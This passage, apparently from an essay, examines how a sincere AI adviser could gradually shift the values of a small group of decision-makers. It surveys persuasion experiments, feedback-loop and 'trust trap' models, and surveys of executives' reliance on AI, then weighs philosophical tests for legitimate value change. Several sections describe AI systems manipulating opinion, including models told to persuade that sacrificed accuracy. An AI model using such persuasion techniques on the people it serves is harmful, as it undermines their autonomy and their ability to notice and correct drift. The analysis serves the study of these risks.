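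The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

Other work on warnings is more encouraging. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people gain some protection from learning that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them and to select its information accordingly. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people doing medical tasks followed fewer wrong suggestions, and picked up less of the AI's bias, when they read how often it was wrong instead of how often it was right. These warnings may have worked better because they gave people something definite to guard against, an opponent in one case and a wrong diagnosis in the other. A warning that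 a sincere adviser may explain some values better than others is much less specific.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the assistant's side easier to call to mind. The last explanation is the closest to selective fluency. But the experimenters had given each assistant a side, which a well-intentioned adviser doesn't have, and they measured only short-term effects. The results bear most directly on drafting the statements in which the principals explain their decisions, a routine task they might easily delegate.

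### Systems told to persuade

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers explicitly told the models to change people's minds. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, then compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Models told to "be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which canvassers draw people out about their own experience. Adapting the message to the individual added less than one point.

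What best predicted success was the number of checkable claims. Each additional claim went with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. This matters for selective fluency because some values have far more checkable claims to offer. Suppose the adviser makes 25 such claims for A and ten for B. Taken literally, the extra 15 would be worth 4.5 points, even if every one of the 35 was true and relevant. (That is only an illustration. The figure describes an association across persuasion strategies, and nobody has tested it on an adviser discussing several options.)

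Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with one or the other, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

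Forty-three of the debaters debated the AI again after two coaching sessions with it, and still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write at a human pace and in messages of about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. So the AI's lead came mainly from how much it could say, and there was little sign that it was unusually skilled at rhetoric.

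The researchers offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If the third explanation is right, listeners are wrongly treating how much a speaker can say as a measure of how much there is to say, as selective fluency predicts.

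None of these systems was an honest informer, because each argued for a side and was sometimes less accurate as a result. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But falsehood doesn't seem to have been what made the systems persuasive. In the 2025 study, a model told to make things up was no more persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were linked about equally strongly with persuasion. An honest system would therefore probably lose little influence by sticking to the truth. It would lose much more by presenting several sides, because the claims for A, B and C would partly offset each other. Its remaining influence would depend on the differences between the cases, and no experiment has measured that influence for a system with no side.

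The effects also fade. A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift remained. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation with an adviser would probably have little effect by the following year, but the principals would be talking to their adviser continually.

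People's opinions can also change without their actions changing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how far conversations changed attitudes and how far they changed behaviour. Supplying information about an issue was among the best ways to shift opinions and the worst way to get people to sign a petition. But in the last of the 2026 experiments, an AI raised much more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. It also used facts, but they were about what a donation would achieve. Most people can change an opinion and then do nothing about it, but this protects the three principals less, since they act largely by telling the adviser what they have decided.

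### Measuring the lean of present models

A few studies have looked at systems that were not instructed to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to testing an adviser that only informs. It compared AI summaries of historical events with Wikipedia entries, using about 1,900 participants. According to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*, those who read GPT-4o's default summaries ended up with more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia. The researchers attribute this to leanings that the model acquired from its training data, which coloured otherwise accurate text.

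In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues asked 336 people whether to change US defence spending. Participants used either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the question in terms of particular values. Although the researchers controlled the content and avoided misinformation and open partisanship, people who used the value-framed chatbots changed their budgets significantly compared with the neutral group. The experiment shows that emphasis can affect decisions on one policy. It doesn't show that current models emphasise some values more than others, because the researchers designed the difference in emphasis.

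Earlier attempts to measure the lean itself mostly used questionnaires. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, and most came out left of centre. Newer models have replaced all 24 and may not lean the same way. Rozado also found that a modest amount of further training could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum. *Values in the Wild* (Anthropic, 2025) catalogued the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in about 300,000 real conversations. The most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. That list partly reflects what people ask for, since a request for help with a job application will bring out professionalism.

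These methods record which positions a model takes or which values it mentions, but they don't measure selective fluency. A model could give a centrist answer to every question and still write a moving defence of liberty and a dull one of loyalty. The 2026 persuasion experiments offer weak evidence of this, because the AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 points on one policy issue to 9.6 on another. Some of that spread must be chance, and some will reflect how well the humans argued. A proper test would have a model write its best case for each of a hundred values, then ask readers who hold each value whether the case represents it well.

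### Would a superintelligence notice and correct itself?

A superintelligent adviser could run that test on itself, along with many better ones, and would want to. A natural objection is that if the adviser can find a flaw that a reader of this argument can see, it will fix the flaw long before the principals' values have drifted.

This is surely right in part, because an adviser can look for unevenness that no theory of value would justify. If it argues for the same principle better in English than in Swahili, or better in the morning than in the afternoon, it can tell that something is wrong without knowing how good the principle is. Rozado's result also suggests that adjusting a model's lean is fairly easy once someone has chosen what it should be.

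Choosing a correction is hard because different problems can produce the same measurements. Suppose the adviser tests its cases for three values on a large panel of readers, and the case for A moves them by 12 points, the case for C by nine and the case for B by six. The adviser may be explaining B badly, B may be the least important of the three, in which case readers are responding as they should, or these readers may be undervaluing something important. Each possibility calls for a different response. To tell them apart, the adviser needs a standard for how well each value deserves to be expressed.

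The adviser should make the case for each value as strong as the value merits. Making every case equally persuasive would be simple, but the adviser would then have to argue for trivial or cruel values until they moved people as much as kindness does. To match each case to its merit, however, the adviser would already need to know how to weigh A, B and C, which is what the principals asked it to help them find out. If it relies on its own estimate of merit, that estimate may have the same gaps as its explanations, and, as with Dai's sincere but biased AI, nothing inside the adviser would reveal them.

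How much this matters depends on whether an AI's skill at moral philosophy improves along with its other skills. If it does, because good reasoning is much the same in every field, a superintelligence should estimate merit well and make only small errors. If philosophical skill needs its own slow feedback, the gap will probably persist, and perhaps widen as the adviser gets better at explaining everything else. An AI as good at moral philosophy as at persuasion, which is what Dai wanted, would largely solve the problem, but no one yet knows how to check whether an AI meets that condition.

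A more limited standard is fidelity. The adviser could revise its account of each value until the people who hold that value agree that it says what they mean, as well as they could wish. This requires no ranking of values, and it would have caught the weak sentence about knowledge that Bruno received. It doesn't settle how forcefully to make each case, because people are usually happy to hear their own side put more strongly. It also depends on having someone to ask. The adviser could consult many patients about A and many scientists and explorers about B, but the people who would benefit from C don't exist yet, so others would have to judge on their behalf whether the adviser had put their case well.

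## How small shifts add up in a small group

A briefing that moves Ada slightly towards the reserve does little harm if the next one moves her back. But if the next thousand all move her the same way, she could end up with values she would never have expected to hold. The long-run effect of framing, agenda setting and selective fluency therefore depends on whether their small effects accumulate or cancel.

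A simple model can illustrate how small shifts add up, though nobody has measured its numbers for any adviser. Each principal's view is a point on a line that represents how much later generations should count relative to people alive today. One unit is the distance between Ada's and Cleo's views when they first consult the adviser. Each consultation moves a principal's view by a constant bias, b, plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the random amounts are independent, then after T consultations the bias has moved the view by bT, and the random part has typically moved it by about s√T.

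With b = 0.01 and s = 0.05, the bias in one consultation is a hundredth of the original distance between Ada and Cleo, and the random movement is usually several times larger. After 25 consultations the two contributions are equal. After 1,000, or about a year at 20 a week, the bias has contributed 10 units and the random movement about 1.6. Without the bias, only the random walk that Armstrong hoped for would remain.

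The bias is hard to notice while its effect is still small. Even if Ada measured her view perfectly after every consultation, she would need about 100 measurements to distinguish the average movement from noise (at two standard errors). By then the bias would have moved her a full unit.

A drift of ten units is ten times the initial distance between two colleagues, which is hard to imagine. The model overestimates drift because it leaves out the other influences on a principal, such as friends, books and personal experience. Suppose these independent influences remove a fraction k of the accumulated drift between consultations. Drift then stops growing when they remove as much as the adviser adds (b), which happens when drift reaches b/k.

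| Consultations | Bias, no pull back | Bias, k = 0.005 | Bias, k = 0.02 | Typical noise, no pull back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Drift settles at half a unit when k = 0.02 and at two units when k = 0.005, although the adviser is equally biased in both cases. A modest change in how much a principal hears from elsewhere therefore affects drift as much as a large change in the adviser's bias.

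The persuasion experiment with GPT-4o gives a very rough estimate of k. About 40% of the shift in opinion remained after a month, which at 20 consultations a week corresponds to a k of about 0.01. Drift would then settle at around one unit. But the participants returned to ordinary lives full of other influences, and the model had argued for a side, so neither estimate transfers reliably to three principals with an honest adviser.

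### Why a shared adviser makes a group less stable

People in a group can correct each other, and their individual errors partly cancel. To see how much this helps, suppose that five principals control the energy supply and act on the average of their views. Let s² now stand for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the random part of one principal's drift over some period. Let r be the correlation between any two members' drift, which is 0 if they drift independently and 1 if they move in step. For n members, the variance of the group's average is

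s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With n = 5 and r = 0, this comes to 0.2s², a fifth of one person's variance. With r = 0.9 it comes to 0.92s², so the group is almost as unstable as a single person. Adding members barely helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.9s² when r = 0.9.

A shared adviser raises r. If the adviser happens to explain the case for the reserve with an unusually vivid example, every member hears that example in the same week. Five people with five unrelated advisers would hear different examples, some favouring other options.

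The formula covers only the random part of the shifts. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the members share, so if the adviser moves each of them by 0.01 per consultation, the average also moves by 0.01. If the members had unrelated advisers, the biases would probably differ and partly cancel.

Drift is harder to notice when members' values shift together. Members who wonder whether their values have changed will probably compare themselves with each other. But if each member's shift has variance s² and any two members' shifts have correlation r, the difference between two shifts has variance 2s²(1 − r), which shrinks as r rises.

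| Typical size of random drift, five members | r = 0 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One member's view | s | s |
| The group's average | 0.45s | 0.96s |
| The distance that opens between two members | 1.41s | 0.45s |

A shared adviser can move the average of the five principals' values twice as far as separate influences would, while the five notice a third as much disagreement. Under separate influences, they drift apart and have something to argue about, while the average stays fairly steady.

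A small closed group is also likely to have a lower k. The head of a government has to answer opponents, journalists and voters who don't share her advisers, and many of them would like to show that she has changed for the worse. Three people who control a vast resource may talk mainly to one another and to the adviser. If only one of them dissents and she gives up or leaves, the group could lose most of the pull back. Large societies can drift too, but they usually contain more people whose views a single source has not influenced.

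### When the adviser learns from the people it advises

An adviser that influences its principals also has to learn from them what they want, and some of what they tell it will be things they learned from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines the resulting feedback loop.

In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, each person makes a noisy measurement, tells the AI what she now believes overall, and hears the AI's summary of everyone's beliefs. She treats the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion. The AI likewise treats her belief as independent evidence, although its earlier summaries influenced it. Both therefore count the same evidence repeatedly and grow more confident each time.

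The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are m people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's summary a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief. Each full trip around the loop, from the people to the AI and back, multiplies confidence by mλ₁λ₂. If this factor is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence from the loop grows exponentially while evidence from new measurements grows only linearly, so early errors become permanent. In numerical runs, beliefs converged on the truth when the factor was 0.9, but at 1.1 all 15 runs settled on a false value.

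Unlike in the simple model above, the group can drift without any bias. A few unlucky early measurements can send it in some direction, and the loop then keeps it there.

With 100 people, a weight just over 0.1 in each direction crosses the threshold. With three principals, the weights would have to be about 0.58, so on this measure a small group is safer unless its members trust the adviser much more. They might, since it would be reasonable to trust a superintelligence more than oneself on most matters, which would put λ₂ above 1. An adviser that is eager to learn what its principals want could also have a high λ₁.

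The model applies more easily to facts than to values, because it assumes that there is a correct answer and that people keep getting new, unbiased measurements of it. It is unclear what would count as a measurement of how much later generations matter.

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in natural language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with views on a topic from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority, which the 100 took to be an expert although it only summarised what they believed. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, they started with an average near the middle and ended at around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 100 received no new evidence from outside, so the simulation resembles the case in which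 k is zero. Real people may also behave differently from a small language model asked to play them.

Qiu and colleagues' data on real users come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and measured their diversity, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if a loop exists, a model that OpenAI has trained on newer human data should narrow what people write about, so they checked whether the trend in diversity turned downward when the website switched to a new version of GPT.

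Qiu and colleagues' main measure pointed towards less diversity after all three of the model switches they could test. Other measures gave mixed results for one of these, the switch to a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence for a general decline is also mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

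The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different users, or be better at tasks that involve a narrower range of topics. Also, WildChat records what people typed, which is a poor guide to what they believed. A woman who used to ask about religion and now asks only for help with tax law hasn't necessarily changed her values. The results are compatible with a feedback loop, but without a theory behind them they would be weak evidence for one.

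### Could the adviser recognise its own echo?

The loop in the mathematical model depends on a mistake that a superintelligence should be able to avoid. If the adviser remembers what it told Bruno in March, it can recognise its own argument when he repeats it in June.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether language models, when given all the information they need, can ignore reports that only repeat earlier ones. The models read a series of reports and had to judge, for example, whether a valve was open. Each report made clear whether its writer had checked the valve or was only passing on an earlier report. A passed-on report adds no evidence, so it should not affect the answer.

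Two small models trained on the task in the ordinary way, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, still shifted their answers by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds after a chain of eight such reports. A shift of 1.0 would move an estimate from 50% to 73%. Training the models to give the same answer whenever the underlying evidence was the same reduced these shifts by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations.

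Huang and colleagues also built a closed loop. In each of three rounds, the model added its own report, then one to three simulated people repeated it, with more repetitions when the model was more confident. Each trained model went through 128 of these sequences. The average shift after three rounds was 1.3 for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi with ordinary training, compared with 0.4 and 0.1 with the new method. The simulated people were a formula that turned confidence into a number of repetitions, and Huang and colleagues say studies with human participants are still needed.

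If training can mostly correct this error in two small models, a superintelligence will probably have little trouble with factual echoes when it knows where a claim came from. People may remain more prone to the error because, as Huang and colleagues note from earlier research, they tend to overlook that several signals share a source. When Bruno and Cleo both repeat the adviser's case for the reserve at dinner, Ada may feel that all three reached the same conclusion independently.

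With values, it isn't even clear what the adviser should do about an echo. If Bruno repeats a wrong figure that he got from the adviser, it should give his repetition no weight. But if the adviser's explanation has led him to care more about later generations, he really does care more about them now, and the adviser again faces Dai's question of whether to defer to the earlier Bruno or the present one. With better records, the adviser would know that it faces this choice, but it still wouldn't know which Bruno to defer to.

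### The trust trap

Principals could protect themselves by relying less on an adviser that seems to be leading them astray. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a situation where this protection fails. The paper uses equations and simulations of people with personal AI assistants, and contains no data from human subjects.

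Each simulated person has a set of values, and the assistant has a picture of those values based on the person's past. Conditions in the world keep changing, and with them the values that would suit the person best. Four quantities determine how well the person keeps up:

- v, the speed at which conditions change;
- w, how strongly the person learns from those conditions;
- α, how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them;
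- λ, how quickly the assistant updates that picture.

A person without an assistant ends up a distance v/w behind, which has the same form as b/k, a steady push divided by a corrective pull. With an assistant, the distance becomes (v/w)(1 + α/λ). In Tomašev and colleagues' standard settings, α and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the distance. A quicker assistant, with a larger λ, adds less to it.

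People in the model use the assistant less when it misunderstands them. The probability that they use it is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of them, and γ is how much misunderstanding bothers the person. At the standard γ of 5, the probability is 1 when the estimate is perfect and 29% when d is 0.5. But d doesn't measure how far the person has fallen behind the world. It settles at v/λ, however strong the assistant's pull is. So the person and the assistant can fall behind together while agreeing closely, and neither gives the other a reason for doubt. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

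In one simulation, a sudden change made everyone's values badly out of date. People whose assistants had a weak influence recovered quickly, while those under a strong influence stayed poorly adapted and kept using their assistants. Calling this a "trap" slightly overstates it, since the equations for a single person imply that she always recovers eventually from a one-off change. At the standard settings, recovery takes nearly three times as long with the simulation's stronger level of influence as with its weaker one.

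These assistants hold back changes in people's values, whereas a biased adviser moves those values in a direction nobody chose. Holding back change can also be beneficial. The model treats changing conditions as the right guide to values, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is wrong when society moves towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights.

The same trap should arise with biased drift. The three principals will naturally check the adviser by asking whether it still understands them and whether they still agree with its reasoning. It will pass if their values have shifted along with its explanations. Bruno and Cleo would have a reason to ask questions if the adviser had shifted only Ada's values, but not if it had shifted theirs too.

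### How much people already rely on AI advice

A large study of real conversations gives some idea of how often people hand over their judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. (Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the models that did the rating were also versions of Claude.)

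Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases involving value judgements, such as a user treating the assistant as her only source of moral guidance, appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. The rate depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. The principals' discussions of A, B and C would be much closer to the conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

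The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgements. The method could have missed such cases because it relies on visible signs in the conversation, and someone who hasn't noticed her values drifting won't express regret about it.

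In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the assistants, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like the conversations in which they defer most, dissatisfaction will do little to counteract the drift.

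Sharma and colleagues argue that such episodes compound, because someone who acts on a distorted judgement changes her circumstances, which then reflect the distortion. They did not measure this, because privacy limited them to examining single conversations. To estimate b and k, researchers would have to follow the same people for months.

People with power differ from ordinary users in having advisers and critics but little time. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey by the firm Charter of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, against 16.3% of other employees. In *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (Sabah, 2026), a Turkish newspaper report, Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, explains executives' trust by saying that they have to answer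 a great many questions at once and that AI lets them sound quick and confident without knowing every detail. If he is right, the job itself encourages reliance on AI, and three people in charge of an enormous resource would feel the same pressure.

Another survey suggests that AI may be replacing other sources of advice. *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (Associations Now, 2026) reports that 46% of British bosses said they relied more on AI than on their colleagues' advice, and 65% felt that decisions had become less collaborative. *Study Finds That Execs Are Already Outsourcing Their Thinking to AI* (Wilkins) adds that 140 of the survey's 200 respondents had second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed. In the model's terms, these leaders are lowering k. The sample is small, though, and the survey's publisher, the technology company Confluent, argues that leaders rely too much on gut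 feeling and need to decide faster using data.

The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, as Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025) reports in Arabic. He said he asked them for a second opinion, including whether he should think the exact opposite. A chatbot used this way could supply some of the dissent that a closed group lacks. But Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, warned that relying on such systems for simple things leads to overconfidence.

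Peter Kyle used ChatGPT for policy advice when he was Britain's technology secretary. A freedom of information request showed that his successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But the government also said that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. A minister who never opens a chatbot may still read summaries that one helped to write, so her sources may be less independent of AI than they look.

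These reports show that some people with power are willing to consult AI often and defer to it, even though current systems make mistakes that a superintelligence would not. Principals whose adviser had been right about nearly everything for years would have better reasons to defer, and would probably do so more. None of the reports shows that anyone's values have changed.

### What could stop the accumulation

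The most doubtful assumption in the simple model is that b stays constant, since an argument may move people less once they have heard it. If the bias faded so that the tenth consultation had a tenth of the first one's effect, the hundredth a hundredth, and so on, 1,000 consultations would add up to less than 0.08 units instead of 10. Whether the bias fades therefore matters far more than the exact value of b. It would probably fade in this way if the principals kept discussing the same question. It would fade more slowly if they brought new questions every week and the adviser answered each with the same habits of explanation.

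Temperament may limit drift too. Someone who has been cautious since childhood is unlikely to become reckless because of how a briefing is worded. Models of opinion sometimes include this as stubbornness, a permanent pull towards a person's first view. Tomašev and colleagues note that in the best-known such model, by Friedkin and Johnsen, people usually don't reach agreement, because each keeps returning part of the way to where she started. Stubbornness would protect firm, long-standing values, but it would do less for the principals' ranking of A, B and C, since they have no settled first view to return to. Ada could remain as cautious as before and still change her mind about whether caution favours saving lives now or building a reserve.

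Rival advisers would help if their biases differed. The formula for groups also applies to advisers. If a principal consulted five advisers equally and their biases were unrelated, the typical size of the combined bias would be about 45% of one adviser's. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be 96%. Systems trained on similar text could easily have similar biases. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) warns that shared models are already creating common blind spots across organisations, but such a warning can't establish how high the correlation is.

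The strongest protection may be bad results that everyone can see. If the group neglects people alive today and deaths rise, those deaths will be evidence against its choice, however well the adviser explained it. Qiu and colleagues similarly mention that human fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, could keep a feedback loop from growing out of control. But results correct mistaken predictions more reliably than they correct changes in what people care about. A principal who has come to value the reserve above everything else will think the plan is working if the reserve is full, even if people alive today are poorer for it.

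Power can also weaken this correction. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to a society whose institutions adapt to what people value. At the model's standard settings, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people respond to conditions, conditions change half as fast as they would under outside forces alone. If everyone also has an assistant, they change a third as fast. People's values then face less pressure to change, because the world has partly adapted to them. Three people with a very large resource might have a similar effect on their own surroundings. They would appoint staff who share their priorities, fund the projects they now admire, and receive reports on the goals they have set, so more and more of the evidence that should correct them would come from surroundings they had arranged.

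## How to tell drift from learning

In January, Ada thinks the group should use the energy to save people alive today (A). By December, after about 1,000 consultations, she ranks the reserve for later generations (C) first. She can explain why, she remembers how her view changed, and she doesn't feel that anyone pushed her. She may have learned something important, or the adviser's habits of explanation may have shifted her view, and she could feel the same either way.

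A change of values is legitimate if the way it happened gives the new values authority, for example, if the person weighed good reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to recognise such a change, but all of them run into problems when applied to Ada.

### Asking Ada

The simplest test is whether Ada approves of the change. Byrnes thinks this judgement should ideally come before the change, because a brainwashed person would also look back on the brainwashing with approval (*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*). Ada's approval in December therefore doesn't rule out drift.

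Ada's January self would probably object that she is now prepared to let 50 million people die early for the sake of people who don't exist yet. But people often reject a view before they understand the reasons for it. A slaveholder's son who became an abolitionist at 40 might have horrified his 18-year-old self, and giving the younger man a veto would have prevented the change. Ada's approval in December doesn't settle the matter either, because she approves only from having come to put C first, just as she would have objected in January from putting A first, and the dispute is about which priority is right.

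Ada could instead approve a method in advance. Suppose that in January she agrees to accept whatever she comes to believe, provided the adviser tells her no falsehoods and answers all her questions. A commenter on Byrnes's essay defends such agreements, arguing that manipulation becomes guidance, therapy or coaching when people consent to it. Someone pointed out in reply that quite a few people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated. Consent is a prediction that one's future self will find the changes beneficial, and it can be wrong. When Ada agreed, she didn't know that the adviser explains the reserve better than it explains anything else, so her conditions didn't cover this.

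Asking for Ada's consent at every step doesn't settle the matter either. In another exchange under the essay, participants discussed an imaginary AI that is honest and obedient but happens to like pink ponies. It openly tells its user that it will keep presenting possible futures in ways that emphasise how good the ponies are, and he can forbid this whenever he finds it manipulative. One participant argued that if such an AI talks the user into a future full of ponies, he must like that future a lot. Another answered that the user might never object, but that he himself, looking at the story from outside, expected severe manipulation. Ada's adviser isn't promoting anything, but Ada has the same problem. In December she is judging the changes in her values after going through them, and nobody can now consult the Ada of January, who had not yet changed.

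Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later Ada would have the same drawback as ParetoUD. It would rule out any change the earlier Ada disliked, however good her later reasons for it.

### How the change came about

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann judges a change of values by the process that produced it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, and that AI systems should not change them illegitimately or prevent legitimate change. By that standard, an adviser might also do wrong by keeping Ada at her January ranking.

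Ammann illustrates the difference with jazz. A man suspects that he is missing something in it, spends weeks listening, and comes to love it. A woman joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up loving it, but only the man controlled how he acquired the taste and could have stopped. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* accordingly treats a change as illegitimate if the person cannot determine it and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so.

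An AI can cause value drift without malice. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that has to guess what its user wants to eat. It will guess right more often if the user's tastes become simpler, so it may gradually turn someone who liked trying new dishes into someone who always asks for a burger and fries.

Ada resembles the man who went looking for jazz, because she asked the questions and could have stopped the conversations or requested the other side at any time. But Ammann calls the influence of recommender systems illegitimate partly because of the order in which they show people things, and because some content is more compelling regardless of how it relates to the viewer's values. Ada's adviser also chose an order and made some considerations more compelling than others. If this is enough to make a change illegitimate, hardly any advice can be legitimate. If illegitimacy requires something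 worse, such as deliberate exploitation, a well-intentioned adviser's influence will always count as legitimate, even when it causes a great deal of drift.

Legitimacy seems more likely to be a matter of degree. The test then depends on how much control Ada had. She could correct a shift in her values only if she noticed it, and the adviser's influence may have been too gradual for her to notice. A commenter on Ammann's essay argues that the difficulty would remain even if the companies building AI systems were completely benevolent, because they would still have to specify which changes count as legitimate.

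### New facts or new values

Ada may have changed her ranking only because she learned new facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes informed preferences from "genuine value change". A person's informed preferences are those she would have if she knew more or had thought harder. In a genuine value change, what she cares about shifts through drift, choice or a transformative experience, and her new preferences are no more informed or rational than her old ones.

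Suppose that Ada multiplies the number of lives each option saves by the weight she gives each life. A life saved today has a weight of 1. Two different histories could have led her from A to C:

| | Lives A saves | Lives C saves | Weight of a later life | Ada's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 million | 100 million | 0.2 | A leads, 50 to 20 |
| December, after new facts | 50 million | 300 million | 0.2 | C leads, 60 to 50 |
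| December, after a change of weight | 50 million | 100 million | 0.6 | C leads, 60 to 50 |

To tell drift from learning, someone could redo the comparison with December's facts and January's weight. C will still win if new facts caused the switch from A, but A will win again if the changed weight caused it.

This check would settle many ordinary cases. It works less well for Ada because she held her January views loosely and may never have had a definite weight. A change of weight can also be the correction of a mistake. Perhaps she chose 0.2 because benefits in distant centuries are uncertain, and the adviser then pointed out that the figure of 100 million already allowed for that uncertainty, so she had counted it twice. Raising her weight to 0.6 would then clearly be learning, even though she has no new facts about the reserve.

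Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the ideal of a good assistant, which respects people's values and lets them change through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection, choice "or even drift". Such an assistant helps people make informed choices and, when a choice is hard, stays agnostic about which option is best. Tan and colleagues give no formula for separating legitimate changes from the rest, and they leave society to agree on the details. The ideal describes how the adviser should behave, but Ada's adviser could have met it all year and still have explained C best.

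### Can Ada explain her view?

If Ada put C first only because the adviser told her to, many philosophers would say something was missing. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to suspect that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but argues that she doesn't understand why it is wrong. Someone who understands can explain why in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and reach the right answer in a similar case where the reasons differ. Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons.

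Paulina Sliwa (2012) replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* that people often ask friends for moral advice and are sensible to do so, for instance when their own interests might bias them. David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that someone who follows her own judgement when a more reliable one is available exposes other people to an avoidable risk of being wronged. Enoch's argument is strong for the three principals, because millions of people would bear the consequences if the principals insisted on thinking for themselves and got it wrong. But it depends on having grounds to believe that the adviser's moral judgement is more reliable, and the adviser's success in science and medicine doesn't provide them.

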